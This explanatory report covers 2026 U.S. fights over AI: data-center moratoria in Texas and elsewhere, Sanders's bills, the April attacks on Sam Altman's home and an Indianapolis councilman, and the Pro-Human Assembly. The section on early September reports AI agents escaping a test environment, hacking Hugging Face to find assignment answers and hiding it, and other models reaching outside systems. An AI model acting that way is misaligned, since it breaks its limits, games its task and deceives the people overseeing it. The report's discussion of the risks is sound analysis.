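More is at stake in Texas, where by August 2026 companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to the main grid, about five times the most it has ever delivered. Data centers made about 90% of the requests. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the grid operator, ERCOT, to pause connections and find out who owned each project, how much power and water it would use, and what tax breaks it received (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit*, 2026). Abbott presented the order as a way to protect Texans' bills and water while still welcoming the industry. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle".

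The pause did get companies to answer questions. When the state had earlier asked 377 data center firms about water and power, only 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Once their grid connections depended on it, 95% of the projects in the audit responded. But as of December 3, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

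In September, Abbott also told the state environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. ERCOT expected to finish its audit by December, according to Data Center Dynamics's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. But the agency resumed issuing permits on November 16, after the governor's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information. There was no sign by November 28 that the pause on grid connections had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The audit reports are due on December 10. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who has promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

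### The national bill

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a national bill on March 25, 2026. In a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, they described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity." The state measures have different purposes. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* reflect the bill's concern with safety and include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

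The halt would stop work on half-finished data centers and upgrades to existing ones. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws requiring the government to approve AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to give workers a share of the wealth AI creates. New data centers would have to meet conditions such as creating union jobs, not raising household electricity bills, and winning the approval of nearby communities.

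The first condition is a strict frontier safety rule, but it applies only when a company releases a product. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without asking anyone, and loss of control could begin during that time. The condition also covers ordinary AI products, so a regulator might spend much of its time on customer service bots. And since one Congress cannot bind the next, a later majority could lift the halt without meeting any of the conditions.

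The Associated Press called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). The House version followed in June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). It had nine co-sponsors, all Democrats (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

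### Training a model and serving it to users

Whether a moratorium slows frontier AI depends on whether the blocked data centers would have been used to train models or to serve them. To train a model, a company runs huge amounts of data through tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which adjust the model's weights over weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so they usually sit on one campus or on a few with fast links between them. Serving, which means running the finished model to answer users, needs only a few chips per answer, so a company can spread this work over many sites.

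Companies don't publish full lists of where they train AI models. The best-known large sites include xAI's in Memphis, OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, and the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Microsoft has sites near Atlanta and in Wisconsin that are linked to each other, and Meta is building in Ohio and Louisiana. None of these is in Maine or New York. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to build in New York and Texas, but Hochul's order would affect a New York site only if it still needed a state environmental permit.

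Masley, the critic of popular claims about data centers and water, estimates that frontier training happens on "maybe a dozen" campuses, and he knows of no ban that has affected one. He thinks most restrictions make AI slower and more expensive for users while training continues. He considers this bad for safety, because the models keep improving while the public has less experience of what they can do.

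Texas has provided a test, since one of these campuses is in Abilene. Oracle, which runs the site, said on September 10 that six of its eight buildings were complete, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around November 1 (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Oracle hasn't confirmed Epoch AI's estimate, but if it is right, the campus was finished in the middle of the pause.

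### How a year's ban becomes five to ten hours

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, according to Masley. The estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley doesn't give the rest of the calculation, but a version with round numbers gives a similar answer. This version uses illustrative assumptions, not Narayanan's, and starts by treating a year without any new data centers as a year of lost progress, or 8,760 hours.

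| Assumption | Delay left |
|---|---|
| The state would have built one-fiftieth of the country's new capacity | 175 hours |
| One-fifth of that capacity would have gone to developing frontier models | 35 hours |
| Half of AI progress comes from more computing power, and half from better methods | 18 hours |
| Half of the growth in computing power comes from new buildings, and half from better chips in old ones | 9 hours |

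The result depends heavily on the state. If a state had a tenth of the country's new capacity, as Texas might, the same steps would give a delay of 44 hours. A ban that closed one of a dozen training campuses would remove a twelfth of the capacity for training, and the last two steps would then give about 180 hours, or a little over a week. The delay would also come late, because a data center blocked this year might not have opened for another two or three years.

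These numbers are guesses, so the true delay could easily be several times longer. Even if Narayanan's estimate is too low by a factor of 100, one state's ban would delay progress by three to six weeks. The estimate also overstates the delay in one respect, because it doesn't account for companies building elsewhere.

### Projects that moved, and one that stayed

The Tucson project switched its plans to county wells after the city refused it water. A project that met opposition in Memphis moved across the state line, according to *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* by the AI Now Institute, a left-leaning research group critical of the industry. AI Now concludes that only a federal halt can prevent such moves. *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, from the free-market Manhattan Institute, agrees that projects will go elsewhere, saying that "if one state doesn't build data centers,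 another will", but treats this as a reason to doubt moratoria.

ITIF (2026), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, warned that New York's pause would risk slowing American AI and pushing investment overseas. Both effects seem unlikely because New York is only one state and has few frontier sites. A developer turned away from western New York would probably try Pennsylvania or Ohio before another country.

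A developer can sometimes overcome a local rejection without moving the project. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), by Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes a case in Saline Township, Michigan, a community of about 3,000 people. Local officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. Michigan law limits a town's power to exclude a lawful use of land entirely, and the developers sued. The township settled, and construction began. A township that size has little money for a long court fight with a developer that has such wealthy backers.

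Schneier and Sanders argue that opposition works best against early, speculative proposals that might never have been built. This makes the totals for blocked projects hard to interpret. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the following three months. By July 2026, analysts at Bernstein Research had classed 38 gigawatts of planned capacity as "stranded" by opposition, according to Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity*.

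These figures combine canceled and delayed projects, and they include developers' plans without adjusting for how likely the projects were to be built. The Texas queue shows how unreliable such plans can be. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally put 204 projects, with 66 gigawatts of demand, in its top tier and left 373 projects, with 302 gigawatts, out of its first study. Some of the projects that opponents count as victories were probably similarly uncertain.

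Most of the moratoria that have taken effect are local, and Brookings's *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* finds that they have had the most success at that level. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* lists moratoria or bans in Groton, Connecticut; Peculiar, Missouri; and Bangor, Maine. In Lysander, New York, the town board unanimously approved a six-month halt in May 2026, at a meeting attended by more than 350 residents, while a 300-megawatt proposal was pending. Several more towns voted for restrictions in November. The most significant local pause may be in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Its board voted in September to pause new applications, Data Center Dynamics reported.

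### When a halt could slow AI

Many bans at once could slow AI more than Narayanan's estimate suggests, because each ban pushes projects into the remaining states, where they compete for the same power plants, transformers and electricians. The first few bans would have little effect, but the delays might grow much longer by the twentieth. Bans in the states with training campuses would matter most, and Hinojosa's promised pause in Texas could be the first.

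Training a model and serving it to users are also less distinct than they used to be. Companies now train models partly by having them attempt millions of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Generating those attempts is much like answering users, so companies can do it at scattered sites. A ban on ordinary data centers could therefore take some computing power away from frontier development.

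But states would struggle to maintain such a front, since each ban makes it more profitable for the remaining states to keep allowing data centers. Some companies are also getting power without using the grid. Kern describes a plant that Chevron is building in West Texas to supply Microsoft with no grid connection. Schneier and Sanders note that the Trump administration is willing to put data centers on federal land over states' objections.

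A national halt would close most of these routes, and Masley thinks slowing AI much would require both a national halt and strong export controls. The Sanders bill has both. It would ban exports of chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws today, so American companies could not build in Canada or the Persian Gulf instead. The Energy Department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to check that construction had stopped.

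Even then, training might be the last thing to slow down, because existing data centers would keep running. Suppose a company uses a quarter of its chips to develop new models and the rest to serve users. Without adding chips, it could double the computing power for development by reassigning a third of the chips that serve users. Users would notice slower answers and higher prices long before the next model was late. A halt lasting several years would be harder to absorb, because the company would run out of chips to reassign. Developers in China could keep building throughout the halt with Chinese chips.

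## The attacks on Sam Altman's home and an Indiana councilman, April 2026

In April 2026, while Maine's legislature was voting on its data center moratorium, the backlash turned violent twice. On April 6, someone fired at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center. Four days later, prosecutors say, a man who believed AI would wipe out humanity threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Neither attack injured anyone. Gunfire near Altman's home on April 12 probably had nothing to do with AI, though many people counted it as a third attack.

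### The shooting in Indianapolis

Gibson, a Democrat, represents Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood already damaged by industrial pollution, including from a lead facility. A Los Angeles company, Metrobloks, wanted to build a $500 million data center there. Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’* that residents, fearing more pollution, had protested for months. On April 1, they packed a meeting of the city's development commission. Gibson told them that the land had been vacant for years and that the project would bring jobs, and the commission approved the rezoning.

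Five days later, shortly before 1 a.m., the attack woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son. According to WFYI (2026), Gibson said someone had fired 13 rounds at the front door and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Some of the bullets landed a few steps from the table where his son plays. Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation. Police had not identified a suspect when CBS News (2026) reported on the shooting.

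The note is the only public evidence of a motive. It repeats the demand the neighbors had made lawfully and does not concern what AI models might do.

### The firebomb in San Francisco

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, of attacking Altman's home. He worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college. The most detailed official account is an FBI agent's affidavit (Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*). According to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama set fire to a driveway gate before dawn on April 10, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

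He was carrying a document in three parts. The first called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, the second discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman. That same day he emailed a version to people at his former college.

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Moreno-Gama published essays about extinction online and, over about two years, posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. *AI populism's warning shots* reports that in one essay he called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were gambling with other people's children. He shared the fear behind frontier safety rules, and his writings also included the populist view of a cruel elite.

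### The gunfire two days later

On April 12, San Francisco police arrested two people in their twenties after a report of shots from a car near Altman's home. They seized three guns and booked the pair for negligent discharge of a gun. The department's announcement, *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), does not mention Altman.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the gunfire had no connection to Altman and that there was no sign that anyone had targeted his home. This denial is fairly strong evidence, because OpenAI had every reason to take a threat to its chief executive seriously. Early news reports had described the gunfire as a second attack on him. Shapiro (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire, days after Molotov cocktail* that it had hit his home but that it was unclear whether anyone had aimed at it. Sun, writing the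 next day, counted it as an attack on Altman. The police later released both suspects while they continued to investigate.

### The court cases

California has charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to murder both Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. If convicted, he could receive 19 years to life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes a firebomb. The first carries five to 20 years and the second up to ten.

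He pleaded not guilty in state court on May 5. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" and blamed a mental health crisis. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. Ward also said the defendant had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the document the police found.

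In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to request a late checkout for him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy. At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but his lawyers said they were not seeking it for now. Ward said he was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial.

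### Condemnation and applause

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Most people who work on AI safety also condemned the attack, including some of Altman's harshest critics. In Indianapolis, the president of the city council called the shooting "an alarming and unacceptable escalation", and Metrobloks said it was shocked.

Altman responded with a blog post that included a photograph of his husband and young son, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). He wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but also suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker* that week might have played a part. The profile is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6, the Monday of that week,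 and had probably planned the trip before he could have read it.

Many comments on Reddit and Instagram approved of the attack. People, some using their full names, joked about it and asked how to contribute to the attacker's bail. Transformer compares this to the celebration of Luigi Mangione after the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024.

Comments can't show how common such approval is, because people who are appalled have less reason to post a joke. Polling on the Thompson killing gives a rough idea. In an Emerson College poll taken later that month, 17% of voters called the killer's actions acceptable and 68% unacceptable. Among voters under 30, 41% called them acceptable and 40% unacceptable, though a poll of 1,000 people includes few voters that young.

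Even these figures may be too high. Westwood, Grimmer, Tyler and colleagues (2022) ran four survey experiments for *Current research overstates American support for political violence* and found that careless respondents and vague questions inflate the results. Earlier estimates of support for partisan violence were typically about six times as high as theirs. Approval of violence against AI executives is therefore probably a minority view, even if it is common among the young people who shape the discussion on Instagram.

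### Do warnings of extinction radicalize people?

Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, said the attack should make the country reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Some AI researchers say that a few companies may soon build something that kills everyone. A person who takes this literally and has no influence over those companies may conclude that killing one executive is the lesser evil. Sun does not blame safety advocates for the violence but thinks they should have expected it, particularly given their more inflammatory language.

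The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, had already parted ways with its director of public engagement over language of this kind. John Sherman, a former television producer who wants safety groups to build a much broader movement, had held the job for a little over two weeks. He left after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

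Moreno-Gama's document repeats the extinction argument, which gives this reading some support. But millions of people have heard the same warnings, and he is the only one known to have acted on them in this way. If his lawyers are right about the psychosis, he might have fixated on some other danger. Even if the warnings are right, killing Altman would not have averted the danger, because OpenAI would have replaced him and its competitors would have carried on. People who accept the warnings therefore still have good reason to reject the violence, and safety groups can say so without softening their view of the risk.

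Transformer argues instead that the attacks happened because safety advocates raised the alarm before they had built a movement that could turn fear into political action. Organizing gives angry people something lawful to do. The article notes that climate campaigners have told the public for decades that its future is at stake. If such messages reliably radicalized people, one might expect a wave of attacks on oil executives, but there hasn't been one.

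The comparison shows that a movement can issue frightening warnings without producing much violence, but not that organizing kept the violence down. Climate change also differs from AI risk in that it has millions of contributors and unfolds over decades, so killing an oil executive would plainly achieve little. Extinction warnings about AI often name a handful of companies and a date only a few years away, which makes an individual executive seem a more important target.

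The April attacks cast some doubt on the idea that a lawful outlet is enough to prevent violence. Moreno-Gama had found PauseAI, and critics of the industry had marched through San Francisco only weeks before. Residents of Martindale-Brightwood had organized for months and filled the commission's meeting, but they lost the vote. If the gunman was one of them, he or she had just seen lawful opposition fail. Transformer's argument may still hold for larger numbers of people, because members have a reason to keep going to meetings when their movement wins something. Moreno-Gama had also posted only a few dozen messages on a chat server, which is much less involvement than belonging to an organization.

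### What research on radical flanks has found

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank can help moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole cause look dangerous. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, Haines (1984) traced the income of the main civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. Outside donors gave more to moderate groups as other activists became more militant and riots spread, which suggests that the donors wanted to strengthen the moderates. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found a similar effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate animal rights or climate group more when they also read about a group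 that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, although the description of the moderate group stayed the same. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

Other studies measured whether the cause itself advanced, with less encouraging results. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, compared places near violent and nonviolent Black protests in the 1960s. Nonviolent protests increased the Democratic share of the vote, while violent ones pushed white voters toward the Republicans in 1968, possibly by enough to decide the presidential election. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) studied 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns against governments worldwide in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* Armed groups fighting for the same cause did not make those campaigns more successful on average. They were associated with lower participation,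 which made success less likely.

These findings are compatible because a violent group can make a peaceful one look better by comparison while driving voters away from what both want. The second effect matters more for safety advocates, since a frontier safety law needs votes in Congress and donations to PauseAI are a poor substitute for those votes.

None of these studies closely matches the April attacks, because a lone attacker is not a faction. The effect in the experiments also depended on people clearly distinguishing the moderate group from the radical one. PauseAI was harder to distinguish from the attacker because Moreno-Gama had posted on its server. Opponents of the Indianapolis data center had a similar problem, because whoever shot at Gibson's door left the opponents' own demand on the doorstep.

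### What changed afterwards

The immediate consequences mostly concerned security and law enforcement. A judge ruled that Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public and kept him in custody. Gold's *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail* (2026) reported that the FBI raided his home in Texas. Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor for Northern California, said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). In June, the two original federal charges were still the only ones pending. WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home* reported that the Indianapolis city council increased security for its meeting on the evening after the shooting,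 and that Gibson attended.

There is little sign that the attacks changed public opinion or policy. Pew's measure of concern about AI hardly moved between June 2025 and June 2026, and New York's legislature still passed its data center moratorium. The firebomb did not deter right-wing supporters of frontier rules either. Bannon and his allies sent Trump their letter on testing powerful models a month later. Safety groups might have gained more support without the firebomb, but nobody has measured that.

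The attacks did not affect frontier AI. Gibson's district had been dealing with a single data center, and nothing suggests that the attack at Altman's gate changed how OpenAI trains, tests or releases its models.

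## Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly, September 2026

On September 15, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, held in a Washington ballroom, and both demanded that the government restrain the AI companies. Frontier safety had been a side issue or had not come up in most of the earlier disputes, but here Sanders warned about AI that escapes human control, and he had a bill to prevent it.

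### How the coalition formed

The Future of Life Institute organized the assembly. The year before, it had worked to defeat the ban on state AI laws. Elon Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn were early supporters of the institute, according to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*. In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in".

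The signatories had little else in common. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry and his wife, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and five Nobel laureates. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute. The White House took the opposite view. A week earlier, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" about AI risks.

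In March 2026, the institute followed up with 33 "pro-human" principles, under which humans must stay in charge of AI, people should keep their liberty, and companies should answer for what their products do. On the right, a group called Humans First took up a similar theme. Its campaign included the May letter to Trump, which Bannon signed, about testing powerful models.

Sanders (2025) had also raised the subject before, in *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?*, a late 2025 op-ed mostly about billionaires and jobs. He wrote of a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could take control of the planet from humans. A free-market conservative who had helped Beck write a book replied in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* that he shared almost all of Sanders's fears but would probably disagree with him about the remedies. He was reluctant to call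 for new regulations at all.

### The alarm of early September

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than a thousand AI agents took part. They were looking for answers to an assignment, and they tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bernie Sanders's Senate office wrote in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta then admitted to similar incidents, and Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three organizations, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

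Sanders cited these incidents on September 3, when he and Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

Five days later, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030. The posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

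Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that both men say current models could not cause extinction. They worry about future systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

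Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believe, because Hubinger confirmed his account and Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. But he did not accuse the company of specific misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment that outsiders cannot check.

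On the weekend before the assembly, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in AI development. President Trump responded on Monday, September 14, writing that "AI taking over the World" was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that companies should police safety themselves, because a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

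The assembly met at an awkward moment for a movement against the AI companies, because the companies' chief executives sounded closer to Sanders on slowing down than the president did. Bannon told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that the "Oligarchs" were finally being forced to admit they had lied about the dangers. Sanders challenged them to stop giving money to super PACs that attack candidates who want stronger rules.

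### What happened at the assembly

Nearly 300 people attended, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The announced speakers included Coxon, Casar, Senator Marsha Blackburn, and Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The list also included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals.

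Many speakers came to talk about issues other than loss of control. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to treat safety as seriously as innovation. Her example was an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training.

Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a companion chatbot, was there to speak about protecting children. She told Curi that parents would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for "a bad AI law". Republican leaders had hoped to make roughly that trade to get preemption through Congress. Frontier safety laws would be among the first preempted in such a deal. Garcia is only one parent, but if other child-safety advocates also refuse the trade, they will help protect those laws even if frontier safety is not their concern.

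Sanders told the audience that AI might surpass human intelligence and escape control, and that it could wipe out tens of millions of jobs. He said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and he urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, who was due at the White House the following week. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he said (Stan 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

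Bannon spoke next. He called AI the defining issue of the time but added, "We're not doomers." He complained that technology executives had money and power without the public's trust. He said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Most of his specific demands were about China. He wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, and to remove all Chinese nationals from the labs and send them back to China.

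### What the two men agreed on

Süddeutsche Zeitung's *The Only Thing Capable of Uniting Bernie and Bannon* (2026) compares the coalition to the saying "the enemy of my enemy is my friend." The comparison fits the speeches, but the two men's demands overlap more than the speeches suggest. The table includes positions each man took before the assembly.

| Issue | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | Ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
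| Today's most advanced models | Pause, then federal approval before release | Government testing and approval before release |
| Who should act | Congress | The president |
| China | A treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | No chips, technology or knowledge for China |
| Chinese researchers | No demand | Remove them from American labs |
| First step | Stop development at home | Cut off China |

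Sanders and Bannon both want the government to decide whether a company may release its most powerful models, and both oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. These are strict frontier safety rules. Both also want to restrict chip exports to China, but Sanders would resume sales under his data center bill if China adopted comparable laws, while Bannon treats China as an enemy regardless of its AI laws.

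Sanders and Bannon disagree more seriously about how to answer Johnson's objection that slowing down would hand China the lead. Sanders wants to persuade China to slow down too, and he pointed to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Bannon wants to keep China so far behind that the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

Either plan might work, but the two are hard to combine. A treaty would require inspections and regular contact between the two countries' experts, and Bannon wants to end that contact. A supporter could reply that Reagan built up American power before he negotiated, and that cutting off chips would give Trump something to offer Xi, but Bannon did not argue this or describe the quarantine as temporary.

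Removing Chinese nationals would not itself be a safety rule, though it might reduce the theft of model weights. It would also slow the companies down, because many of their researchers are Chinese, but some of them would take their expertise to Chinese labs.

Sanders and Bannon also chose different routes, but both depended on Trump. Bannon said Congress would take too long and that the restrictions would "have to be executive action", though Trump had called the danger a hoax the day before. Sanders needed Trump to sign his bill and negotiate his treaty. Trump and Xi later agreed to hold talks about AI but did not agree to pause it.

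### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on September 23, as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was among the original sponsors. The bill's main provisions would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

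Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence before they introduced it. On September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* described a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which models on sale in 2026 arguably did already. The later version, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds humans "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. That fits better with Casar's assurance that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". But regulators would still need a way to tell, before a company finishes training a model, whether it will meet the definition.

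The pause has a more precise threshold. It applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), and the new department would adjust the number each year. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 400 trillion operations per second during training. At that speed, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about a month, and a campus with 400,000 would reach it in less than a day. The pause would therefore cover smaller developers as well as the frontier companies.

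During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Unlike Sanders's data center bill, this one would therefore cover models that a company trains and uses only internally. As The Standard describes it, the pause also seems to prevent a company from fixing a released model that turned out to be dangerous, because a fix would be a modification.

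The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president could end it quickly by hiring fast and approving weak rules, or prolong it for years by leaving posts empty. The October 2025 statement set a harder test by asking for scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely.

After the pause, developers would need a federal charter and have to open their systems and facilities to inspectors, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill would also ban what Casar called "AI building AI" and models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons. Frontier companies already use AI heavily in their own research, so a strict reading of the first ban would change their daily work.

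Individuals who recklessly break the main rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", in which the government dissolves them.

Unlike the data center bill, the September bill does not combine its safety rules with measures on wages and electricity. In June, Sanders had put his plan for sharing AI wealth in a separate bill, which would tax the stock of the largest AI companies. In the spring, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* had observed that the populist moment was not working out as AI safety advocates had hoped. The September bill was much closer to what the stricter advocates wanted.

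Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of current development. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, called a ban a "profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Existing products would stay on the market, so people would lose only the benefits of later models, though these could be very large. Whether they outweigh the danger depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and Hubinger and Castro would give very different estimates.

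Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, and they will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Ansari wants Democrats to take up the pause and the ban on the first day of the new Congress, though Trump would presumably veto them. A day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was replacing "artificial" with "super" because he thought it sounded better, and did not seem to know that "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Milder federal bills had better prospects, and Trump set up an AI task force in October. There is no sign, however, that the assembly changed how any company trains or releases its models.

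### Do voters share the fear?

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement came out alongside a poll of American adults. In the poll, 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% said it should wait until someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Almost three-quarters wanted strong regulation, and 5% wanted no regulation. The institute is a campaign group with an interest in such results, but other pollsters have found similar views on regulation.

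The first group's view is close to Sanders's permanent ban, and the second group's is closer to the statement Bannon signed. A temporary ban could therefore attract about twice as much support as a permanent one, although some of the second group might accept either.

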